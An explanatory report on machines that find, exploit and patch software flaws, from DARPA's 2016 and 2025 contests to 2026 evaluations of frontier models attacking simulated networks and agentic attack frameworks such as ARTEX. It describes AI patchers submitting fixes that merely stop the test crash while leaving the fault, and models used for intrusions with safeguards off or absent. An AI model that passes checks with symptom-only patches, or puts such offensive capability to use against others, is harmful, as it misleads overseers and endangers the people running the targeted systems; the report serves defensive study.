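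The machines did much worse on a challenge that should have been easier. Cromulence's *CROMU 00093* describes a program modelled on three services involved in the spread of the 1988 Internet worm. One flaw was a simple buffer overflow, equivalent to the one Miller's group had found in the input routine of the Unix file transfer program. The others involved a built-in password and a debugging mode that gave access to a command shell. *CROMU 00093* predicts that all three will be easy to find, prove and patch. Jima, Rubeus and Galactica launched PoVs at the challenge between rounds 47 and 60, and every one failed.

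The obstacle was probably that the challenge consisted of four cooperating programs, one of which received all the input and passed it to the other three. Cromulence had warned that this might confuse some analysis systems, because few challenges worked that way. One of the clearest results of the final was that a machine could handle a notoriously difficult bug in one program while other machines failed on a textbook flaw that input reached by an unfamiliar route.

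The machines also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. Nextgov's *Highlights from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) mentions one unintended vulnerability, while Communications of the ACM refers to several. Either way, the machines were not limited to the kinds of mistake that had been planted. They produced 421 pieces of security software, presumably mostly patched programs. Walker told Nextgov that they had patched many flaws "without damaging software or availability". That was true of many patches, but Mechanical Phish alone had to withdraw 17.

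### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest against 14 human teams. Walker told DARPA's news service that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking," though he thought automation might have an advantage in the first few minutes.

Mayhem finished last in the 2016 DEF CON CTF. The organisers' *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (LegitBS, 2016) lists Mayhem with 72,047 points, the team above it with 73,368 and the winner, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), with 113,555. It also reports that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. The small gap between the bottom two scores does not prove that Mayhem was nearly as good as the team above it, because the contest used the Cyber Grand Challenge format, in which a team could presumably earn a large part of its score just by keeping its services running.

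Mayhem also had technical trouble. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Vamosi interviewed members of Mayhem's team and PPP for a ForAllSecure podcast. DARPA was so worried about leaks that it made the DEF CON organisers build a separate system to run the game, and nobody had properly tested Mayhem on it. The new system swapped the sender and receiver in the traffic records, so an attack on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem. A human team could notice the mistake and reverse the labels, but Mayhem could not interpret the data. Alex Rebert, who led Mayhem's team, spent much of a night fixing the problem, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes.

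This mattered because players learn many exploits by studying attacks in their own traffic. It also means Mayhem had human help during the contest, which the rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge would have forbidden. The game system's failure to run teams' PoVs again in later rounds explains less, because LegitBS corrected this afterwards and the published scores include the correction.

The trouble could easily account for the 1,321 points between Mayhem and fourteenth place, but it is much less likely to explain the more than 41,000 between Mayhem and PPP. One of Vamosi's interviewees, who had worked on Mayhem and played for PPP, said the human contest had perhaps a dozen challenges, all very hard, while the machines' final had many easy and medium ones. Another who had been on both teams said he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms. Walker had predicted before the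 trouble began that Mayhem would finish last.

Mayhem surprised its opponents at least once. PPP had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte just outside the permitted memory. The team could use it to crash the program but thought an exploit would be very tedious to build. While one member was still working on the bug, Mayhem exploited it against them. Its exploit used the zero byte to make the program restore the wrong set of variables, which let it take control in a second step. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches, because the members who had helped build Mayhem knew it did not add back doors.

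Shellphish came tenth with 78,044 points. According to Vamosi, the tenth-place team used its machine from the earlier contest alongside its human players. Rebert pointed out that such a result is hard to interpret because nobody can tell how much the people and the machine each contributed.

### Attack and defence outside the contest

The final showed that machines could find, prove and patch flaws for more than nine hours without human help. Researchers had automated most of these steps before 2016, but separately. Several machines had serious faults during the final, but all seven scored tens of thousands of points more than an idle machine would have if opponents had exploited its services in every round.

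In the final, the machines failed to prove 62 challenges vulnerable, although each contained at least one deliberate flaw. According to LegitBS, competitors in the qualifier had found flaws in more than 99 of 131 programs. The two results are not directly comparable, because the qualifier accepted a crash as proof and had a different timetable, but the difference suggests that much of the machines' difficulty was in turning a crash into a working exploit.

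It is harder to tell whether speed favours the attacker or the defender, but Xandra's results give some evidence. Its opponents exploited it 61 times but, by Davidson's count, got past its defences only once. If both counts are right, nearly all the losses occurred before a patch took effect, while the original, unprotected program was still running. The rules imposed part of that delay, but faster patching would still have helped Xandra, at least against opponents that seldom studied its patches closely.

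The contest also gave attack and defence an unusually equal start. The machines ran on the same hardware, received each new program at the same moment, and could see their opponents' patches. On an ordinary network, an attacker may have known about a flaw for months before the defender starts looking, and fast repair can help only once the defender has learned of it.

The software was also simpler than most real code. According to the US Department of Defense, DARPA officials said the contest was not the answer to all cybersecurity problems. Team Shellphish call Mechanical Phish a "glorified research prototype". It could analyse, exploit and patch ordinary Linux programs only if they used very few system calls, and extending it to other programs would take significant engineering work.

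Walker had already warned in *Machine vs. Machine* that the first generation of these systems would not be able to defend production networks or compete meaningfully with expert analysts. He compared them to the driverless vehicles in DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge, which were not ready for the highway.

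## What did DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, add?

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. It used real open-source projects, whereas the programs in the 2016 final were small and written for an operating system that existed only for the contest. The new contest also let the machines use language models. The machines no longer attacked each other, and a patch was worth three times as many points as a proof that a flaw existed.

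DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. According to Trail of Bits (2025), whose machine came second, the rules prohibited human interaction, as they had in 2016.

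### Real projects in place of DECREE

The most detailed study of the final is *SoK* (2026) by Zhang, Park and colleagues. The machines worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges with 63 planted flaws. The organisers built the challenges from 24 projects, which ranged in size from libexif, a reader for the data that cameras store in photographs, with about 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and no team used up either budget.

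The machines received the source code, so this was white-box testing. They now patched that code instead of machine instructions, so a project's maintainers could read and adopt the patches.

The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, though the organisers had to add some of them first. Each project had at least one harness, a small program that passes an input to one part of the project's code. A PoV was an input that reliably crashed the project through a harness. This standard was easier to meet than the one in the 2016 final, where a machine had to control the crash or leak a secret. A PoV from the second contest therefore gives less information about what an attacker could do with the flaw.

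In 16 of the challenges, the machines had 12 hours to search a whole project for flaws. In the other 32, they had six hours to examine a recent change to the code and find any flaw it had introduced or exposed. The flaws were more varied than in 2016, including not only memory errors but also path traversal, in which an attacker makes a program use files outside its permitted folder. But the referee still required a crash or a similar failure, so the password-reset flaw in the login service would again have scored no points.

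The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and modelled them on old flaws, because a language model might have memorised published ones during training. Some of the planted flaws were not very realistic. At least three were back doors labelled with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, and a machine could fix the software by deleting them.

### Points for repair

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four ways to earn points. A machine could earn up to 2 points for a PoV, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for judging whether a static analyser's warning was correct. It could also earn up to 7 for a bundle, a statement of which PoV, patch and warning concerned the same flaw, but it lost points if any of the links was wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would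 save, or waste if it was wrong.

The value of a PoV, a patch or a judgement fell steadily to half by the deadline. For a PoV or a patch, DARPA multiplied the full value by

time factor = 0.5 + time left / (2 × total time)

It then multiplied a machine's total for each challenge by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of the machine's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate.

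Suppose a machine has 12 hours and submits a PoV after three, earning 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, and a patch after six, earning 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. A bundle linking the two earns half their combined value, or about 3.1, for a total of about 9.4. If the machine also submitted three patches that fixed nothing, only three of its six submissions would be accurate, so r = 0.5. The multiplier would be 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, reducing the total to about 8.8.

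The three bad patches together lowered the score by about 0.6 points, while one more good patch would have added at least 3. A machine could therefore submit some guesses without losing much. With twelve bad patches, however, r would be 0.2 and the machine would lose 41% of its points.

A second patch for a flaw the machine had already fixed counted as inaccurate, but a second PoV for the same flaw did not. All seven teams submitted PoVs as soon as they had them, but several were more careful with patches. Shellphish, for example, waited at least an hour so that it could choose a small set of patches covering all the crashes it knew about.

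To score, a patch had to pass the project's functional tests and stop every known PoV for the flaw, including those from other teams and the challenge's creators. DARPA also banned patches that merely hid a flaw. Its example was a patch that removed every instruction for releasing memory because the program released the same memory twice. The general hardening that worked well for several machines in 2016 would probably have scored few points under these rules.

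### How language models and fuzzers fed each other

The finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace older security tools or supplement them, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which draws on interviews with all seven teams. But every team's system ran many fuzzers in parallel, and six of the seven used language models to write the fuzzers' starting inputs.

Suppose the toy program from the discussion of fuzzing expected a compressed message and unpacked it before checking for OPEN. A fuzzer would rarely reach the check, because changing a byte of compressed data usually makes it impossible to unpack. A constraint solver like Driller's also has trouble with an operation as complicated as compression. A language model can read the source code and write a short script that puts OPEN in front of 96 other bytes and compresses the result, which gives the fuzzer a seed that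 reaches the faulty copy.

Machines in the final got past several real checks of this kind, including compression, URL encoding and text patterns. All the machines failed on two flaws in curl, a data-transfer program, where the input had to get through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling. Zhang and colleagues think the models' errors accumulated from one step to the next.

Five teams passed their models' failed attempts to their fuzzers, which might turn a near miss into a crash by changing a few bytes. Three teams also showed their models which code the fuzzers had reached, and sometimes gave them an input that reached a suspicious line without triggering the flaw, so the model only had to find a way to trigger it.

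The top three machines combined the two techniques differently. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built Atlantis to include any technique that found something the others missed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how it ran three general-purpose fuzzers side by side on C programs, along with more specialised ones. Language models wrote scripts that generated inputs in the format each harness expected. A central program pooled these inputs with those the fuzzers found and sent the useful ones back to all the fuzzers. The team's logs are incomplete, but 84 of the 118 PoVs they record as passing verification came from one module, which combined language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution.

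Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final, designed Buttercup as a fixed sequence of small tasks. It used language models only where ordinary tools were weak, and avoided the most powerful reasoning models in the belief that cheaper ones could handle a task if it was small enough. The models wrote seeds and attempted PoVs, which went to the fuzzers, but the agent that wrote PoVs got no help from the fuzzers in return. (An agent here is a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next.)

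The security company Theori gave language models the most control. Its machine, RoboDuck, began with a list of suspected bugs compiled by language models and a static analyser, and ranked them partly by how much probability a model assigned to its own answer. One agent tried to write an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to turn that input into a crash. RoboDuck could also patch a suspected bug it had not proved, but it waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch.

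The scores don't measure how much the language models contributed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug built BugBuster mainly around fuzzing and program analysis, and spent only $1,100 on language models. BugBuster still earned more points for PoVs than any other machine except Atlantis.

### Scores and breakdowns

The table shows how the machines earned their points. It leaves out the points for judging warnings, which never came to more than ten.

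| Machine | Score | PoVs | Patches | Bundles | Lost to inaccuracy | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 0.6 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 16.3 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 13.5 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 0.1 | $2,900 |
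| BugBuster | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 0.3 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.1 | $600 |

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Atlantis scored in all of them. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive at first, but Buttercup's score levelled off after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth.

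The likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Its 47 harnesses each took up about 21 gigabytes once compiled, or about a terabyte of disk space in total, and a machine that managed its storage badly could crash. This is a hypothesis, because the teams chose which of their records to send to the organisers, and those records often don't show why a machine stopped.

Other machines had trouble too. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of an error in its submission code, which is why it came sixth despite being so good at finding flaws. Shellphish set Artiphishell's language-model budget incorrectly. Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

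Kim and colleagues had designed Atlantis to contain such failures. It gave each challenge its own group of servers, so a crash on one did not stop work on the others, and it carried unspent money forward to later challenges. Team Atlanta spent the most, a total of $103,300 compared with $39,600 for Trail of Bits. The breakdowns probably account for some of that difference, because a system stops spending when it breaks down.

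Several members of Team Atlanta, including its director, Taesoo Kim, co-wrote the later study, and a gift from the team helped to pay for it. They had reason to present the winner favourably. But they attribute the gap to rivals' crashes, which is less favourable to Atlantis than crediting better techniques would have been, and they also report its failure on Apache POI. Their co-authors include members of two other finalist teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest.

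The accuracy penalty, not stability, explains why Theori's RoboDuck finished third. Before the penalty, RoboDuck was about seven points ahead of Buttercup. Only 32% of RoboDuck's counted patches were accurate, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. The penalty moved Theori from second place to third, which reduced its prize by $1.5 million.

### What simpler tools could do

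After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws ordinary techniques could handle. They first ran parallel fuzzing without any language model, gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and repeated this three times. The fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. The fuzzers had an advantage because they ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, while the competing machines had to divide their resources among all the harnesses.

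Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs tended to expect highly structured input, their sample files were poorer, and many of their flaws made a program run endlessly or use up its memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Together, the competing machines found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, 14 of them in Java. In 15 of the 22 cases, the machine had a recent code change that roughly located the flaw. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this success to language models. Only a few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways, and of the 22 flaws, the two machines with fuzzers designed to target chosen code found none that the other machines missed.

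The machines also missed flaws that plain fuzzing found. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only when the same input ran twice. The organisers ran each PoV up to 100 times, but some machines ran the input once and discarded it when there was no crash. Another project had five separate overflows in one long function, which some machines counted as one flaw.

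Zhang and colleagues conclude that a machine that reliably applied simple techniques under contest conditions would have finished in the top three, though nobody has built one to check. The contest seems to have rewarded handling many awkward projects more than solving very hard problems.

### Patches that stop the crash but leave the cause

The same study tested two fairly simple AI patchers. One was MultiRetrieval, a small agent taken from Atlantis that searches the code and proposes a repair. The other was a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, from August 2025. Both received a working PoV and the crash report for every flaw, so they did not have to find the flaws themselves.

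A program first checked that each patched project compiled, no longer crashed on the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and passed its functional tests. Claude Code's patches passed for 53 flaws, and MultiRetrieval's for 57. Two experts then read these patches and found that 20 of Claude Code's (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's (46%) were wrong.

Some of the wrong patches fixed the symptom but not the cause. For example, several flaws made a program loop forever on a malformed file. The right repair was to correct the mistake that kept the loop from ending, but the patchers often just limited the number of iterations. The PoV then finishes in time and the patch passes, but the faulty logic remains, and a valid file that needs more iterations than the limit may be only partly processed.

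Other patches blocked only one way of triggering a flaw. In two projects, a memory-handling function left a pointer to memory the program had already released. The patches changed the code that called the function instead of the function itself, so any other code that calls it could still trigger the same flaw. MIT's repair of the shifting pointer in Multics had a similar weakness.

A patch can also remove the flaw but break something else. One patch for an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures because it mishandled neighbouring pixels that the conversion depended on. Another was supposed to check whether links inside an archive pointed outside the permitted folder, but it also rewrote the links. The functional tests covered neither case.

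The stronger competing machines did somewhat better. About 84% of Atlantis's counted patches and 79% of Buttercup's were accurate, from which Zhang and colleagues infer that 16% to 21% were wrong in this way. The comparison is rough, because the machines chose which patches to submit and the contest also counted redundant patches as inaccurate. All 11 of Artiphishell's counted patches were accurate, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. The more accurate machines generally tested a patch against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model review the patch.

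### Adding up the flaws

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven machines together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes them as 68% of the flaws identified. Of the individual machines, Kim and colleagues credit Atlantis with the most flaws, 43.

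DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, which is hard to interpret. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as a successful PoV, patch, judgement or bundle, and puts total spending at $359,000. That implies about 2,360 successes, but the later study, which leaves out duplicates, lists only about 590 submissions, right and wrong. Duplicates may explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for one flaw. The same spending works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the machines patched, though this includes the cost of several machines working on the same flaw.

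The machines could also score for real flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18 of these, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days in 10 projects, of which the machines patched 12. Neither source explains the difference. The later figures probably reflect further review, because Kudu Dynamics kept updating the contest data during the study, and DARPA had lowered its count of planted flaws from 70 to 63 after the event. Every team found at least one real flaw. The maintainers of one C project had independently found and fixed one of DARPA's 18.

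## What can AI models now do against real software, and can defenders keep up?

Specialist teams built the machines in the AI Cyber Challenge for that one contest. By 2026, a general-purpose model could often carry out a long attack by itself when a tester gave it a goal and some ordinary security tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

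Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

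With only ten attempts, chance alone would put the newer version of Mythos Preview at least this far ahead nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that in later AISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones on average.

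These ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have arranged the vulnerabilities in a chain, so a complete attack path always exists. The ranges have no defensive software and nobody monitoring them, so an action that would set off an alarm in a real company has no consequences for the model. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

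AISI also uses a set of smaller tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say how much better, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

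### A hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network encrypts or signs its internal traffic, requires administrators to use a dedicated workstation, and monitors each computer for malicious activity. The goal was to recover a password record that would give control of the research network, and AISI did not plant a route to that record.

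AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

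Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's defences were automatic, with no security staff to investigate an alert or disconnect a computer. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that the models could break into a network than of what they can do once inside, for which it is good evidence.

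The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. A laboratory network with no old equipment and no careless users may well be harder to enter than many real ones.

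An outside assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, points to the same weakness in the models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all of the company's challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion challenges, compared with 51% for the older model. It also had no success against Irregular's fully hardened targets, though it consistently found and exploited serious flaws in other targets. If real networks are similar, the models have become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at going unnoticed, so a team that watches its network closely may still catch them.

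### Flaws in ordinary software

Evidence from software in everyday use differs because nobody knows in advance how many flaws the software has. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, and first offered it to organisations that maintain widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

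All these figures come from Anthropic, which had a model to promote. The Mozilla figure is probably the most reliable, because developers rarely fix a bug they don't believe is real.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what had happened to those 6,202 by 22 May.

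| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They found that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

About 9% of the findings that people checked were false alarms, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic projects from these rates that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, but this assumes that the findings people checked first were typical of the rest. The 530 reported flaws also include some that nobody had confirmed, because some maintainers asked for findings before anyone had checked them. Anthropic sent 1,129 such unchecked reports, including 175 that the model rated high or critical.

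Some of the flaws had survived years of human inspection. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, one had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. Another, in the wolfSSL cryptography library, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that show a website is genuine. The maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

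A test can also turn up new flaws by accident. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. The model also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI then began reporting to the maintainers.

### From report to repair

The argument that defenders will benefit from these models depends largely on who can use them first. A developer can scan a program before releasing it, when no attacker has a copy. Anthropic's figures suggest that repair can be fast when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

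AISI had a similar experience on a small scale. In a two-week exercise, its staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. They found and fixed several of these mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Open-source repair was much slower. By late May, maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says this may understate progress because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also says several maintainers were short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor reports that other people had produced with AI. Maintainers have to spend time on a false report before they can tell it is false, so even a system that is right 91% of the time can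 add to the backlog if it reports enough flaws.

Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That presumably includes only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so the average for all 530 will be longer.

Suppose a small project can repair one serious flaw every two weeks, and a scan finds 20 in one day. Software companies usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery, to give the maintainers time to fix it. The project will have repaired six of the flaws by then, and will need 40 weeks to repair them all. It could have kept up easily if it had found the flaws one at a time over several years. A better scanner makes this project safer in the end, but for most of a year the project has known, serious flaws that it has not fixed, and someone else with a similar model may find them too.

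### From patch to attack

After the maintainers release a patch, users remain exposed until they install it. The patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see which code changed and work out where the flaw was.

This comparison used to require a skilled person. *Google and FBI warn the public* (The Blaze, 2026) quotes Google's threat analysts as saying that attackers increasingly use language models to "fully automate the reverse engineering of patches" and then attack servers that have not installed them. The quoted passage gives no figure for how long this takes. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, but few could do so if they have to test an update first and take a service offline to install it.

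Many of the attacks that governments reported in 2026 used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let one or more AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion. These attacks did not depend on new flaws or slow patching. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that several of the frameworks began as tools for authorised testing. According to the NCSC, the frameworks mostly look for easy openings, such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured services.

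The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached a similar conclusion. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks. The agency said the frameworks had changed the speed of attacks and the number of organisations one attacker could target, but not the techniques attackers used or the vulnerabilities they targeted.

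According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI said that some intrusions using ARTEX, one of the frameworks, went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that attackers with little technical skill could run several at once. The security company CrowdStrike attributed breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days to one Chinese group that used ARTEX.

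Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks this changes which organisations have to worry. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and a small company with unusual software received little attention. An agent can examine that company's old web pages and forgotten services for the price of some computing time. Roth also points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. He recommends removing services and features that nobody needs, so that attackers have less to exploit.

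The frameworks also usually favour speed over stealth, a weakness that defenders can use. They make bursts of unusual traffic and are likely to touch decoys, such as fake passwords placed where no legitimate user would look. This fits Irregular's finding that the newest model was no better at evasion than its predecessor.

### Who has the models first

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to try to give defenders a head start. The first participants in April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic (2026), and the company committed $100 million in usage credits. This helps most people indirectly, since they use software from these organisations. It does less for a hospital or a town council that runs old software and has nobody to install the updates.

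The head start is also short. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can run a copy without supervision. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at its cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. AISI warns that these results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

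Four months is barely enough time for one round of patching and updating. If maintainers patch a flaw before the 90-day limit, the finder usually waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can update. A flaw patched on day 80 therefore becomes public around day 125, slightly more than four months after its discovery. By then, an open model as good as the one that found the flaw may be available, and some users will still not have installed the patch.

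Attackers have not had to wait for such models. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly ran DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no noticeable safeguards when a user described the attack as a penetration test. Others steal access to closed models. Amazon described an operation in which attackers used stolen account keys to pay for AI that searched for more keys.

For now, the models probably help defenders most where one organisation writes the code, can scan it before release and can update every copy quickly, as with a web browser. They probably help attackers most where volunteers maintain the code or users rarely update it. None of the published counts can show which effect is larger overall. Anthropic can count the flaws that maintainers fixed, but there is no way to measure how many attacks those fixes prevented.

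### What people still add

In April 2025, AI teams in a contest run by the training company Hack The Box solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and did about as well on them as the human teams. People did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) later compared humans and AI more closely, using a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant. The researchers also gave the challenges to four autonomous agent programs, each run with three different Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It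 ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use.

Most of the human participants were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest, so the result does not show that the agent could beat most professionals. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge. On the other hand, the newest model in the study dates from 2025, and scores depended heavily on the model used. The program that came second with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 1,100 points with the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

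Judging by the assistant's records, many contestants added very little. Most had said beforehand that they would work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, the median contestant replied with the output 23 seconds later, and contestants rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the challenges read some of the records and thought these contestants were only passing messages between the AI and the computer.

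The better players gave the AI information it did not have, such as what they suspected, which ideas they had ruled out and what had happened when they ran a command. One successful team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, a clue similar to the login service's slow reply described earlier. Contestants with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. Contestants who knew little about security tended to follow a wrong idea for a long time, and so did the autonomous agents.

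People still did better than agents at reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Their success rate was about ten percentage points higher, probably because the work needs many different tools and a long series of steps that depend on earlier ones. Tang and colleagues suggest letting an agent do most of the work while a person occasionally checks and redirects it.

Real work also lacks the clear proof of success that a contest provides when an agent finds the flag. In the Glasswing scan, Anthropic needed six outside research firms to check which findings were real and how serious they were, and maintainers had to design fixes that would not break their software.

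### When the tester attacks someone else

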